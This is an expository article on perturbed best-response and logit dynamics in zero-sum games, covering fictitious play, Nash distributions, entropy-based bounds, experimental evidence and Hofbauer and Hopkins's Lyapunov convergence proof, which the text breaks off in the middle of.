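# Convergence of Perturbed Best-Response Dynamics to Nash Distributions in Zero-Sum Games

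## What is the perturbed best-response dynamic?

The perturbed best-response dynamic is a pair of differential equations in game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide. It describes two players, or two large groups of players, who play the same game repeatedly, with each side continuously moving towards a good reply to what the other is currently doing. The reply is "perturbed" because it is a smoothed version of the exact best reply, and a positive number called the temperature sets the amount of smoothing.

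Much of the interest in the dynamic concerns two-player zero-sum games, in which one player wins exactly what the other loses. *Learning in Perturbed Asymmetric Games* (Hofbauer and Hopkins, 2004) proved that in these games, at any positive temperature, the dynamic has a single rest point and converges to it from every starting point. This rest point is called the Nash distribution, and it generally differs from the Nash equilibrium, the textbook prediction for the game.

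### Games, mixed strategies and equilibrium

A two-player game in matrix form is a table of payoffs, written as a matrix A. Player 1 picks one of n rows and player 2 simultaneously picks one of m columns. If they pick row i and column j, player 1's payoff is the entry aᵢⱼ. In a zero-sum game player 2 gets −aᵢⱼ, so one can think of the entry as a payment from player 2 to player 1, as Robinson does in *An Iterative Method of Solving a Game* (1951).

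In matching pennies, a simple zero-sum game, each player shows heads or tails. Player 1 wins 1 if the coins match and loses 1 if they differ. An opponent who knows a player's choice can win every time, so both players have a reason to randomise. A mixed strategy is a list of nonnegative probabilities, one for each action, that add up to 1. We write x = (x₁, …, xₙ) for player 1's mixed strategy and y = (y₁, …, yₘ) for player 2's. The set of all mixed strategies for a player is called a simplex. It is a line segment if the player has two actions and a triangle if the player has three. Its corners are the pure strategies, which put all the probability on one action.

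If the players use x and y, player 1's expected payoff is x·Ay, the sum of xᵢaᵢⱼyⱼ over all rows and columns. The i-th entry of Ay, written (Ay)ᵢ, is action i's expected payoff against y. A best response to y is a mixed strategy x that maximizes x·Ay. Because the payoff is linear in x, a best response puts all its weight on the action with the highest (Ay)ᵢ, or spreads it in any way over the actions that tie for highest.

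A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies, each of which is a best response to the other. In the only Nash equilibrium of matching pennies, both players show heads half the time. A zero-sum game also has a value, which is the highest average payoff player 1 can guarantee by choosing x, whatever player 2 does. John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 establishes that this is also the lowest limit player 2 can put on player 1's average payoff by choosing y. The value of matching pennies is 0.

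### Fictitious play and its jumps

The oldest proposal for how players might find an equilibrium came from George W. Brown at the RAND Corporation, who wanted a way to compute solutions. *Some Notes on Computation of Games Solutions* (Brown, 1949) presented several dynamical systems whose steady states solve a matrix game, and one of them became known as fictitious play. Two players play the game repeatedly. Each keeps a tally of the opponent's past actions, treats the observed frequencies as the opponent's mixed strategy, and plays a best response to them. Brown conjectured that this procedure finds the value of a zero-sum game, and Robinson proved it. As *Brown's Original Fictitious Play* (Berger, 2007) points out, the players in Brown's version update in turn, while in nearly all later work they update simultaneously. Robinson's proof covers both versions.

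Matching pennies illustrates this kind of convergence. Suppose both players start with heads, update simultaneously, and repeat their last action when indifferent. Player 1 then plays heads 3 times, tails 10 times and heads 18 times, while Player 2 plays heads once, tails 6 times and heads 14 times. The runs keep getting longer. The overall frequencies of heads approach one half, as Robinson's theorem requires, but neither player ever randomizes, and an observer could predict the next move almost every time.

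So beliefs converge while behaviour does not. Berger notes that if play converges, it must be constant from some round on, and the limit is a pure equilibrium; if only beliefs converge, their limit is a Nash equilibrium that may be mixed. Matching pennies has no pure equilibrium, so play cannot converge. This does not matter when fictitious play is used to compute equilibria, and Sorin (2015), in *Topics on strategic learning*, cites a result of Rivière that average realised payoffs also converge to the value. But it makes fictitious play a much less convincing account of how people learn to randomise. Hofbauer and Sandholm (2002), in *On the Global Convergence of Stochastic Fictitious Play*, attribute the problem to the best response itself. If player 1 believes that player 2 shows heads with probability 0.49, the only best response is tails; at 0.51, it is heads. At exactly 0.5, every mixed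 strategy is a best response, so the rule does not select one.

The same defect carries over to continuous time. In fictitious play the (t+1)-th observation moves the average by a fraction 1/(t+1) of the distance to the newest action. Treating these shrinking steps as a smooth flow, and speeding up the clock to make up for the shrinking, gives the best-response dynamic

ẋ ∈ BR(y) − x,  ẏ ∈ BR(x) − y,

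where BR stands for the set of best responses and the dot for the rate of change. When the best response is unique, x heads straight for that corner of the simplex, and it changes direction when y crosses a line of indifference. The sign "∈" in place of "=" marks the difficulty: the right-hand side is sometimes a whole set of directions, so this is a differential inclusion and not an ordinary differential equation. One starting point can have many paths. Hofbauer and Sigmund (2003), in *Evolutionary Game Dynamics*, give the example of a single population in a two-action game where both pure strategies are equilibria and a mixed equilibrium lies between them. A path that starts at the mixed equilibrium may sit there for any length of time and then leave for either end.

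### Smoothing the best response

The remedy is a small change in what the players maximise. Facing y, player 1 now chooses the mixed strategy p with the highest perturbed payoff

p·Ay + τ v(p),

and player 2, facing x, chooses the q with the highest −x·Aq + τ v(q). Here τ > 0 is the temperature, and v, the perturbation function, depends only on the player's own mixed strategy. (The two players may have different ones.) It is smooth and strictly concave, so the maximiser is unique, and it becomes infinitely steep at the edge of the simplex, so the maximiser gives every action some probability. The results are the perturbed best responses p(y) and q(x). They vary smoothly with the opponent's strategy, with no jumps and no ties.

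One interpretation, from Hofbauer and Hopkins, is that this payoff includes a control cost because some mixtures are harder to carry out than others. In matching pennies, an even mixture is probably easier to carry out than one with probabilities 1/999 and 998/999, and the cost grows as the mixture becomes more lopsided. The other interpretation, random shocks to payoffs, leads to the same formulas in the main example.

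That example takes v to be Shannon entropy, v(p) = −Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ, which is largest when all actions are equally likely and zero at the corners. It is one of the few cases with an explicit solution. Write uᵢ for (Ay)ᵢ, the expected payoff of action i. Player 1 maximises

Σᵢ pᵢuᵢ − τ Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ

subject to the probabilities adding up to 1. With a Lagrange multiplier λ for that constraint, the first-order condition for each pᵢ is

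uᵢ − τ(log pᵢ + 1) − λ = 0.

Solving for pᵢ gives exp(uᵢ/τ) times the factor exp(−1 − λ/τ). The factor is the same for every action, and since the probabilities must add up to 1 it can only be one over the sum of the exponentials. Hence

pᵢ(y) = exp((Ay)ᵢ/τ) / Σₖ exp((Ay)ₖ/τ).

This is logit choice. Entropy has infinite slope at zero, so the maximiser gives every action positive probability, and the constraint that probabilities cannot be negative never binds.

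Under logit choice the odds of one action against another are exp(payoff gap/τ), so they depend only on the payoff difference relative to the temperature τ. If two actions' payoffs differ by 1, then at τ = 1 the odds are e to 1, about 2.72, and the player chooses the better action with probability 0.731 and the worse one with probability 0.269. At τ = 0.1 the odds are e¹⁰ to 1, about 22,000, and the probabilities are 0.99995 and 0.00005. A very high temperature makes choice nearly uniform (at τ = 10 the better action gets only 0.525), and as τ falls to zero logit choice approaches exact maximisation. At intermediate temperatures the player trades expected payoff for entropy. For example, if the payoffs are 1 and 0 and τ = 1, always choosing the better action gives a score of 1, while the logit mixture loses 0.27 of expected payoff but gains 0.58 of entropy, for a score of 1.31.

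The perturbation smooths the jump in matching pennies. Against an opponent who plays heads with probability y₁, heads earns 4y₁ − 2 more than tails. As y₁ rises from 0.49 to 0.51, the probability of heads in the exact best response jumps from 0 to 1. In the logit response with τ = 0.1, it rises from 0.40 to 0.60, which is still steep, but it takes every value in between, including one half.

### The dynamic and its two readings

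Putting the perturbed best responses in place of the exact ones gives the perturbed best-response dynamic:

ẋ = p(y) − x,  ẏ = q(x) − y.

Each strategy moves towards its current target at a speed equal to the remaining gap. If the target were fixed, the gap would shrink like e⁻ᵗ. But the target for x depends on y and the target for y depends on x, so both targets move as the strategies change, which makes the dynamic difficult to analyse. With logit choice, the system is called the logit dynamic.

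In matching pennies with τ = 1, for example, suppose player 1 shows heads with probability 0.9 and player 2 with probability 0.5. Player 1 is indifferent between the two actions, so the logit target is an even mixture and x₁ falls at rate 0.4. Player 2 wants to mismatch player 1, who mostly shows heads, so player 2's logit target is 0.168 and y₁ falls at rate 0.332. At the same point, the unperturbed dynamic allows x₁ to move at any rate between −0.9 and 0.1, whereas the perturbed dynamic has exactly one path from every starting point.

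There are two ways to read the equations. In the first, x and y describe two large populations, one for each role in the game, whose members meet at random. *Evolution in Games with Randomly Disturbed Payoffs* (Hofbauer and Sandholm, 2005) derives the dynamic from the behaviour of individual members. Each member keeps playing one action and reconsiders it at random times, on average once per unit of time. A member who reconsiders picks action i with probability pᵢ(y). The share of the population using action i therefore loses members at rate xᵢ and gains them at rate pᵢ(y), and the difference, pᵢ(y) − xᵢ, is the right-hand side of the equation. (Members who reconsider action i and pick it again count in both rates, so they cancel.) In a finite population, the equation gives only the expected change, and the actual change varies randomly around it.

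In the second reading there are just two people, and x and y are beliefs. Here x is the record of player 1's past action frequencies, which player 2 takes as a forecast, and y is the same for player 2. After t rounds player 1 draws the next action from p(y), and the record changes on average by

(p(y) − x)/(t + 1).

Without the factor 1/(t + 1), this is the perturbed best-response dynamic. Hofbauer and Sandholm remove the factor by rescaling time, so that time in the differential equation grows like the logarithm of the number of rounds. One unit of time takes the players from round 100 to about round 272, and the next takes them to about round 739. Research on this learning process, called stochastic fictitious play, addresses the separate question of whether the actual, random record follows its expected motion.

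In the second reading, the record x and the behaviour p(y) still differ, as they did in fictitious play, but the smoothing makes p continuous. So if the beliefs converge, the players' choice probabilities converge too, and the players actually randomise in the limit.

### Rest points and stability

A rest point of this dynamic is a pair of strategies (x, y) at which neither strategy changes. This happens when x = p(y) and y = q(x), so that each strategy is the perturbed best response to the other. Such a pair is called a Nash distribution.

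A rest point can exist without paths from elsewhere converging to it. A rest point is stable if paths that start close enough to it stay close forever, and attracting if paths that start close enough converge to it. Neither property implies the other. Hofbauer and Sandholm describe a flow that runs clockwise round a circle and stops at only one point. Every path converges to that point, but a path that starts just past it first travels almost the whole way round, so the point is attracting without being stable. A rest point with both properties is asymptotically stable. It is globally asymptotically stable if, in addition, paths from all starting points converge to it, which rules out a second rest point or a cycle. In zero-sum games, the perturbed best-response dynamic has a globally asymptotically stable rest point.

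Convergence is hard to check by solving the equations, because they rarely have a closed-form solution, and for most perturbation functions even p(y) has no formula. The usual alternative is to find a Lyapunov function, a quantity defined at every state that falls along every path except at rest points, rather like the height of a ball rolling in a bowl. (Some papers use the opposite sign, so that it rises.) If the function also has a single lowest point, and that is the rest point, all paths must converge to it.

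For the unperturbed dynamic in matching pennies, Hofbauer and Sigmund give the Lyapunov function |1 − 2x₁| + |1 − 2y₁|, where x₁ and y₁ are the two players' probabilities of heads. This is twice the sum of their distances from one half. When both probabilities are above one half, player 1 moves towards heads and away from the equilibrium at rate 1 − x₁, while player 2 moves towards tails at rate y₁. The function changes at rate 2(1 − x₁) − 2y₁, which is minus its current value, so it shrinks exponentially even though player 1's term is growing. A proof for the perturbed dynamic needs a different function, but it must also allow for the possibility that one player may be moving away from equilibrium at a given moment.

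### Where the idea came from

Smoothed best responses are older than the dynamic. Hofbauer (2000), in *From Nash and Brown to Maynard Smith*, found a version of them in John Nash's unpublished 1950 thesis, which used continuous approximations to the best response to prove that equilibria exist. Nash's approximation used only actions whose payoff was less than a small amount below the best. In 1973 John Harsanyi gave an economic reason for smoothing. In his model, small random shocks affect each player's payoffs, so a player who never deliberately randomises still looks random to the opponent.

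Drew Fudenberg and David Kreps added these shocks to fictitious play in 1993, creating stochastic fictitious play. They showed that behaviour converges along with beliefs in games with two actions per player. In 1999, Michel Benaïm and Morris Hirsch used stochastic approximation theory to connect the long-run behaviour of the random process with the differential equation. A convergence proof for the equation could now help establish where the random process settles, but no such proof existed for games with more than two actions per player.

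In 2000, Hofbauer found a Lyapunov function for symmetric games, in which both players have the same actions and payoffs and a single population plays against itself. It covers symmetric zero-sum games, among others. Ed Hopkins and Hofbauer extended the method to games between two distinct players in a working paper that year, which was published in a journal in 2005. Between the two versions, Hofbauer and Sandholm showed that every smooth choice rule arising from random payoff shocks also arises from some perturbation function v. The Lyapunov functions could therefore be applied to Fudenberg and Kreps's model, and they were used to prove that stochastic fictitious play converges in zero-sum games with any number of actions.

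## Why does it rest at Nash distributions and not at Nash equilibria?

The rest points, where x = p(y) and y = q(x), are exactly the Nash equilibria of another game, as Hofbauer and Hopkins observe. In that game, the players receive perturbed payoffs: x·Ay + τv(x) for player 1 and −x·Ay + τv(y) for player 2. Because p(y) is the only strategy that maximises player 1's perturbed payoff against y, x = p(y) holds exactly when player 1 cannot raise that payoff by moving away from x. The same reasoning applies to player 2 and y = q(x).

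With entropy as v, these two payoffs add up to τH(x) + τH(y), where H is Shannon entropy, so the perturbed game is not zero-sum as it stands. A harmless adjustment makes it so. Player 1 has no influence over H(y), so taking τH(y) away from player 1's payoff changes none of player 1's choices, and the same is true of taking τH(x) away from player 2's. Player 1 then receives

f(x, y) = x·Ay + τH(x) − τH(y)

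and player 2 receives −f(x, y). At a rest point x maximises f for the given y, and y minimises f for the given x, which makes the pair a saddle point of f. Cen, Wei and Chi (2021), in *Fast Policy Extragradient Methods for Competitive Games with Entropy Regularization*, design algorithms that compute this point. They note that there is only one, because f is strictly concave in x and strictly convex in y. (The Lyapunov proof gives uniqueness for other perturbation functions too.)

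### Why exact equilibria are not rest points

A perturbed best response gives every action positive probability, even a strictly dominated one. An equilibrium that leaves an action unused, as every pure equilibrium does, therefore cannot be a rest point.

At a Nash equilibrium where every action has positive probability, all of player 1's actions must earn the same against y, or player 1 would drop the worse ones. So x·Ay is the same for every x, and the perturbed best response is the strategy that maximises τv(x). At any temperature, this is the strategy with the largest v. For entropy, that is the uniform mixture, so player 1 moves away from the equilibrium strategy unless it is uniform.

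Exact maximisation would leave player 1 free to choose any mixture here. Leslie and Collins (2002), in *Convergent Multiple-Timescales Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Normal Form Games*, give this difficulty as one reason for smoothing. Smoothing selects a single mixture, but it is usually not the equilibrium mixture.

The logit Nash distribution is therefore also a Nash equilibrium only if both players' equilibrium strategies are uniform, and then the two coincide at every temperature. This happens in matching pennies and standard rock-paper-scissors. Other perturbation functions peak away from the uniform strategy. If x* is an equilibrium strategy that uses every action, then v(p) = Σᵢ x*ᵢ log pᵢ is largest at p = x*, and with a matching choice for player 2 the equilibrium becomes the rest point. But choosing these functions requires already knowing the equilibrium.

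### A worked example

Take matching pennies and raise one payoff, so that player 1 wins 2 instead of 1 when both players choose their first action:

A = [[2, −1], [−1, 1]].

Players 1 and 2 choose their first actions with probabilities x₁ and y₁. Player 1 earns 3y₁ − 1 from the first row and 1 − 2y₁ from the second, a difference of 5y₁ − 2. Player 2 earns 2 − 5x₁ more from the first column than from the second. Both differences are zero at x₁ = y₁ = 0.4, which is the only Nash equilibrium, and the value of the game is 0.2.

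Under logit choice the log of the odds equals the payoff difference divided by τ, so the Nash distribution solves

log(x₁/(1 − x₁)) = (5y₁ − 2)/τ,  log(y₁/(1 − y₁)) = (2 − 5x₁)/τ.

These equations have no neat solution but are easy to solve numerically. The table's last two columns compare the players' combined gain from switching to exact best responses with an upper bound that is proved next.

| τ | x₁ | y₁ | Combined gain | Bound |
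|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.511 | 0.486 | 0.480 | 13.86 |
| 1 | 0.489 | 0.391 | 0.195 | 1.386 |
| 0.1 | 0.409 | 0.393 | 0.032 | 0.139 |
| 0.01 | 0.401 | 0.399 | 0.003 | 0.014 |

The equilibrium strategies are the same for both players, yet at low temperatures x₁ ends up above 0.4 and y₁ below it, because each player's mixture depends on a payoff difference that the opponent's mixture determines. Player 1 chooses the first row with probability near 0.4 only if that row is worse than the other by τ log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.405τ, which requires y₁ to be about 0.081τ below 0.4. By the same calculation, player 2 chooses the first column with probability near 0.4 only if x₁ is about 0.081τ above 0.4. At τ = 0.1 this estimate gives x₁ ≈ 0.408 and y₁ ≈ 0.392, close to the true values.

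At high temperatures both players are near an even mixture, but x₁ rises from 0.4 to above 0.5 before falling back toward 0.5 as τ increases. At τ = 10 it is 0.511. When player 2 mixes almost evenly, the first row has the higher expected payoff for player 1, who therefore chooses it slightly more than half the time despite the noise.

### How much the players give up

The Nash distribution may be close to a Nash equilibrium in payoffs even if its probabilities are some way from the equilibrium probabilities. A natural measure of closeness in payoffs is the total amount the two players could gain if each switched to an exact best response while the other kept the same strategy, which papers on optimisation call the duality gap. It is zero at a Nash equilibrium and positive everywhere else.

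At the logit Nash distribution it is at most τ(log n + log m), where n and m are the numbers of actions. The proof takes only a few lines. Since x maximises player 1's perturbed payoff against y, every other strategy z satisfies

z·Ay + τH(z) ≤ x·Ay + τH(x).

Let z be a pure best response to y. A pure strategy has zero entropy, so

maxᵢ (Ay)ᵢ − x·Ay ≤ τH(x) ≤ τ log n.

The left-hand side is player 1's gain from best responding. The last step holds because entropy over n actions is at most log n. The same argument bounds player 2's gain by τ log m, and adding the two bounds gives the result. *Breaking 1/ε Barrier in Quantum Zero-Sum Games* (2025) proves the same inequality for quantum games, with density matrices in place of probability vectors and their dimensions in place of n and m.

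In the example the bound is 2τ log 2, or about 1.386τ. The actual gain is about a seventh of that at τ = 1 and a little under a quarter of it at τ = 0.1. There is an exact formula that explains the slack. Under logit choice the payoff of action i is τ log xᵢ plus a constant that is the same for all actions, so player 1's gain is

τ(H(x) + log maxᵢ xᵢ).

The bound omits the second term, which is negative. For a player with two actions, the full expression never exceeds about 0.28τ, while the bound is 0.69τ. The bound is proportionally tighter when there are many actions. If a player has 1,000 actions and one has a payoff 5.4τ higher than each of the others, logit choice selects the best action only 18% of the time because there are so many alternatives. The player gives up 4.4τ, and the bound is 6.9τ.

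The bound also gives a way to choose the temperature. Setting τ = ε/(log n + log m) guarantees that the players lose no more than ε between them. Cen and colleagues use a quarter of this value, which leaves room for the error of an algorithm that only approximates the Nash distribution. Because the dependence on the number of actions is logarithmic, squaring the number of actions for both players only halves the temperature.

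However, a small gain does not mean that the strategies are close to equilibrium. Multiplying every payoff in the example by 0.01 while keeping τ at 0.1 gives the Nash distribution in the table's first row, because only the ratio of payoffs to temperature matters. Player 1 then chooses the first row with probability 0.511 instead of 0.4, but the two players together lose less than 0.005.

### What happens at low temperature

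Hofbauer and Sandholm consider any finite game, with any number of players, and perturb its payoffs with a sequence of random shocks whose distributions concentrate at zero. Their Proposition 3.1 shows that if the corresponding rest points converge, the limit is a Nash equilibrium of the original game. For zero-sum games with logit choice, the bound gives a quick proof. The combined gain goes to zero as τ falls to zero, and because the gain varies continuously with the strategies, it is exactly zero at any limit of the rest points.

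The proposition does not imply that every Nash equilibrium is such a limit. Hofbauer and Hopkins point out that "regular" equilibria are, roughly those that are isolated and survive small changes in the payoffs. When τ is small, each regular equilibrium has a perturbed equilibrium near it, which converges to it as τ goes to zero. The equilibrium in the example above is regular. But some zero-sum games have a continuum of equilibria, and most of these cannot be limits because there is only one Nash distribution at each temperature.

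As the perturbation goes to zero, the logit Nash distribution converges to the equilibrium with the greatest total entropy, H(x) + H(y). In a zero-sum game, any mixture of two equilibrium strategies for the same player is also an equilibrium strategy, and any equilibrium strategy for player 1 forms an equilibrium with any equilibrium strategy for player 2 (see, for example, *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory*, 2023). The set of equilibria is therefore convex, so a strictly concave function such as total entropy has a single maximum over it.

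To see why, let (x, y) be the Nash distribution at temperature τ and (x*, y*) any Nash equilibrium. Neither player gains perturbed payoff by switching from the Nash distribution to the equilibrium strategy:

x*·Ay + τH(x*) ≤ x·Ay + τH(x),
−x·Ay* + τH(y*) ≤ −x·Ay + τH(y).

Adding these, the terms in x·Ay cancel and leave

(x*·Ay − x·Ay*) + τ(H(x*) + H(y*)) ≤ τ(H(x) + H(y)).

The equilibrium strategy x* guarantees player 1 at least the value of the game, so x*·Ay is no smaller than the value. Likewise y* holds player 1 to the value, so x·Ay* is no larger. The bracket is therefore zero or positive, and dropping it gives

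H(x*) + H(y*) ≤ H(x) + H(y).

So at every temperature the Nash distribution has at least as much total entropy as any Nash equilibrium. (In the worked example, the totals are 1.362 at τ = 1 and 1.346 at the equilibrium.) As τ falls to zero, any limit of the Nash distributions is an equilibrium, and by continuity it also has at least as much entropy as every other equilibrium. Only one equilibrium has this property, so the Nash distributions converge to it. The same argument works for any other perturbation function v that is continuous on the whole simplex, including its edges. The limit is then the equilibrium with the largest v(x) + v(y), so a different perturbation function can select a different equilibrium.

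Leal (2026), in *Which Nash Equilibrium?*, tests several algorithms on small games with this kind of freedom, including games where player 1 has an exact duplicate of an action. If player 1 has two identical versions of heads in matching pennies, their equilibrium probabilities must sum to one half, but player 1 can split that half between them in any way. The even split has the highest entropy, so the logit limit is (0.25, 0.25, 0.5). At positive temperature, the duplicate also changes the total probability of heads. At τ = 1 the total is 0.587, compared with exactly 0.5 when there is only one version. Logit choice treats the copies as separate options, so the rest point depends on how the actions are listed, even when the lists describe the same game.

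In another of Leal's games, player 1 has two risky actions and a safe one that always pays the value of the game. The equilibria are the mixtures (p, 2p, 1 − 3p) with p between 0 and 1/3. The logit limit is the equilibrium with the most entropy. Setting the derivative of the entropy to zero gives (1 − 3p)/p = 2^(2/3), so p = 0.218 and player 1 uses the safe action about 35% of the time. Ordinary fictitious play, which has no smoothing, ended at p = 0.332 in Leal's runs, which puts almost no weight on the safe action. The algorithm R-NaD, which pulls each player towards a reference strategy and repeatedly resets that reference to the current strategy, ended at p = 0.218. R-NaD also reached the equilibrium with the most entropy in all 162 randomly generated games of a similar kind.

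Those results are for R-NaD starting from uniform strategies. When Leal started it from other references in Kuhn poker, a miniature card game, it reached other equilibria. The proof above covers single-matrix games at falling temperature, but not a moving reference in games with several moves, for which Leal only conjectures the corresponding rule.

### Three names for the same point

The idea that a mixed equilibrium is the limit of slightly noisy play goes back to Harsanyi's model of payoff shocks, and the result is usually called the purification theorem. Harsanyi used the shocks only to explain why players would mix in exactly the equilibrium proportions when all proportions give the same expected payoff, so the shocks shrink to zero in his theory.

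McKelvey and Palfrey (1995), in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, kept the noise and treated it as a fact about people. They used statistical models of choice, in which better options are more likely but not certain, and defined a quantal response equilibrium as a fixed point at which each player responds in this way to the noisy behaviour of the others. They estimated the amount of noise from experiments. They also studied the logit version of the model as the noise vanishes. Its equilibria approach Nash equilibria, and in generic games, meaning all but exceptional ones, the limit selects just one, even if the game is not zero-sum. Zero-sum games with a continuum of equilibria are among the exceptions, and for them the limit follows from the entropy argument.

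The term "Nash distribution" comes from research on learning algorithms. Leslie and Collins say that an algorithm converges if it reaches a Nash distribution at a fixed temperature. They use a separate name because players who learn only the values of their actions generally cannot play a Nash equilibrium, but can reach a Nash distribution if they respond smoothly, as *Individual Q-learning in normal form games* (2005) shows. Leslie and Collins recommend a small temperature for anyone who wants to learn the equilibrium itself. Lowering the temperature during play is a different procedure and raises questions about speed.

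### Evidence from the laboratory

Besides describing an algorithm's error, Nash distributions make a prediction about human behaviour that differs sharply from the Nash equilibrium prediction. In a mixed equilibrium, player 1's probabilities have to keep player 2 indifferent, so they depend on player 2's payoffs and not on player 1's own. Under logit choice, players tend to use an action more when it gives them a higher payoff.

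McKelvey, Palfrey and Weber (2000), in *The Effects of Payoff Magnitude and Heterogeneity on Behavior in 2x2 Games*, tested this with versions of matching pennies. A row player chose up or down and a column player chose left or right. Up and left paid the row player 90 cents in one game and 40 cents in another, while down and right paid the row player 10 cents in both. The other two outcomes paid the column player 10 cents, and the loser always got nothing. These games are not zero-sum, but Hofbauer and Hopkins show that all two-by-two games whose only equilibrium is mixed are rescaled zero-sum games. Each session had 12 Caltech students, paired at random. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2002), in *Risk Averse Behavior in Generalized Matching Pennies Games*, list the results by session, and the averages are below.

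| | Up, 90-cent game | Up, 40-cent game | Right, 90-cent game | Right, 40-cent game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Logit, τ = 6.6 cents | 0.89 | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| Observed | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.77 | 0.68 |

The logit row uses a temperature that Goeree and colleagues estimated from an earlier experiment by Jack Ochs, whose games had the same payoffs up to a change of units. Row players chose up more often when it paid them more, as logit predicts and Nash does not. But they chose up only 64% of the time in the 90-cent game, where logit predicts 89%. The column players' figures are very close to logit. The comparison between the games is less certain than the averages suggest, because the 40-cent game had only two sessions, with frequencies of up of 0.46 and 0.64. The 90-cent game had six, with frequencies between 0.61 and 0.68.

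Goeree and colleagues attribute the weak response to risk aversion, since 90 cents is worth less than nine times 10 cents to someone who dislikes risk. To test this, they ran a game in which each player had a safe action and a risky one. They prove that if players are risk-neutral, column players choose the risky action at least half the time in every quantal response equilibrium. In six sessions with 68 subjects, column players chose it 35% of the time. A model with both logit choice and risk aversion fitted this game and the earlier ones, with nearly the same estimate of risk aversion in each (0.42 to 0.44). Estimates of the temperature τ varied more, from 0.010 to 0.150, which Goeree and colleagues attribute to differences in payoff scales, subjects and procedures. These results therefore give little support for measuring τ in one game and using the same value in another.

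Logit choice also failed a test in the original experiment. Multiplying a player's payoffs by four should have the same effect as dividing that player's temperature by four, but McKelvey, Palfrey and Weber found little sign of this effect. Risk aversion may explain this too, because in the fitted model it almost exactly offsets the change in payoffs. But a good fit is weaker evidence for a model with more parameters. Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007), in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium*, show that without further assumptions about the noise, some quantal response equilibrium can match any behaviour in any game. The experiments therefore test logit choice, which has one free parameter, much better than they test noisy equilibrium in general.

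The effect of a player's own payoffs also does not appear in every experiment. In *Revisiting the Asymmetric Matching Pennies Contradiction in China*, Leng, Lian and colleagues (2023) had students at Tsinghua University play similar games for 50 rounds. In the game with the larger payoff difference, row players were within about three percentage points of the Nash frequency of one half. Column players were further off, choosing right 71% of the time in one session, where Nash requires 87.5%. This gave the row players a clear incentive to favour their high-paying action, but they did not do so. Neither Nash equilibrium nor plain logit choice explains this behaviour, which Leng and colleagues could fit only by assuming that players also like to see their opponents earn less.

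## How does the Lyapunov proof work in zero-sum games?

The experiments test whether people end up near a Nash distribution, while Theorem 3.2 of Hofbauer and Hopkins shows that the dynamic itself always converges to one in zero-sum games. The theorem also covers rescaled zero-sum games, for which one player's part of the Lyapunov function gets an extra weight. The proof below is for the plain zero-sum case and doesn't use a formula for p(y) or q(x).

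### The function V

Player 1's perturbed payoff is

π₁(x, y) = x·Ay + τv(x)

and player 2's is

π₂(x, y) = −x·Ay + τv(y).

(Writing v for both players' perturbation functions only saves subscripts.) Against y, the most that player 1 could get is π₁(p(y), y). Player 1's shortfall is the difference between this and the perturbed payoff of the current strategy x:

V₁(x, y) = π₁(p(y), y) − π₁(x, y).

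Player 2's shortfall is likewise

V₂(x, y) = π₂(x, q(x)) − π₂(x, y),

and V is the sum V₁ + V₂.

Neither shortfall can be negative, since p(y) and q(x) are maximisers. Because the maximisers are unique, V₁ is zero only if x = p(y), and V₂ only if y = q(x). So V is zero at a Nash distribution and positive everywhere else.

Suppose both players mix evenly in the game from the worked example, A = [[2, −1], [−1, 1]], with τ = 1 and entropy as v. Player 1's expected payoff is 0.25 and the entropy of the mixture is 0.693, for a total of 0.943. Playing the first row with probability 0.622 would raise the total to 0.974, so V₁ is 0.031. Player 2's total is −0.25 + 0.693 = 0.443, and playing the first column with probability 0.378 would raise it to 0.474, so V₂ is also 0.031. V is therefore about 0.062.

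Other papers give this function a different name or sign. *Decentralized Best-Response-Based Learning in Two-Player Zero-Sum Stochastic Games* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) calls it the entropy-regularized Nash gap. Hofbauer and Sandholm use −V, so their function is strictly concave and rises along every path. They use the letter V for the cost of a mixed strategy, which is −τv in the notation here.

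### Why there is only one Nash distribution

When the two shortfalls are added, the players' current payoffs cancel. V₁ contains −x·Ay, V₂ contains +x·Ay, and what remains is

V(x, y) = G₂(x) − τv(x) + G₁(y) − τv(y),

where G₁ and G₂ are the highest perturbed payoffs the players could get:

G₁(y) = max over z of [z·Ay + τv(z)],  G₂(x) = max over w of [−x·Aw + τv(w)].

(The formula that Hofbauer and Hopkins print at this step has a wrong sign and a stray factor of τ in the payoff terms, but their argument is sound once these are corrected.)

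The cancellation matters because x·Ay is neither convex nor concave when x and y vary together. It behaves like the product of two numbers, which curves upwards when both rise together and downwards when one rises as the other falls. With this term gone, every remaining part of V is convex. For a fixed z, z·Ay + τv(z) is a linear function of y plus a constant. G₁ is convex because it is the maximum of such functions, and G₂ is convex for the same reason. Since v is strictly concave, −τv(x) and −τv(y) are strictly convex. V is therefore the sum of a strictly convex function of x and a strictly convex function of y, which makes it strictly convex in the pair (x, y).

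The Nash distribution is unique because V is strictly convex and never negative. If there were two Nash distributions, V would be zero at both. A strictly convex function is lower at the midpoint between two points than the average of its values at those points, so V would be negative at the midpoint.

This shows that there is at most one Nash distribution, but not that one exists, because a strictly convex function can have a positive minimum. Existence follows from Brouwer's fixed point theorem, by which any continuous map from a closed, bounded, convex set to itself maps some point to itself. The map that sends (x, y) to (p(y), q(x)) is continuous and takes the set of pairs of mixed strategies to itself. Its fixed points are exactly the Nash distributions, so at least one exists. Faizal, Ozdaglar and Wainwright (2024) argue for existence this way in *Finite-Sample Guarantees for Best-Response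 Learning Dynamics in Zero-Sum Matrix Games*. This existence argument works for any finite game, and only uniqueness depends on the game being zero-sum.

Because V splits into a part for x and a part for y, each player's half of the Nash distribution also solves a problem of its own. Player 1's strategy minimises G₂(x) − τv(x). This is the same as maximising the lowest value that player 2 could force on

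f(x, y) = x·Ay + τv(x) − τv(y),

the payoff function whose saddle point is the Nash distribution. So player 1's half is a maximin strategy, as in von Neumann's theorem, but for the perturbed game.

### Why V falls along every path

Now let x and y follow the dynamic, so that ẋ = p − x and ẏ = q − y, where p is short for p(y) and q for q(x). Assume for now that x and y give every action positive probability, so that the gradient ∇v, the vector of partial derivatives of v, is finite.

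Player 1's shortfall has two parts. The first, π₁(p, y), changes because y moves and because p moves with it:

d/dt π₁(p, y) = (Ay + τ∇v(p))·ṗ + p·Aẏ.

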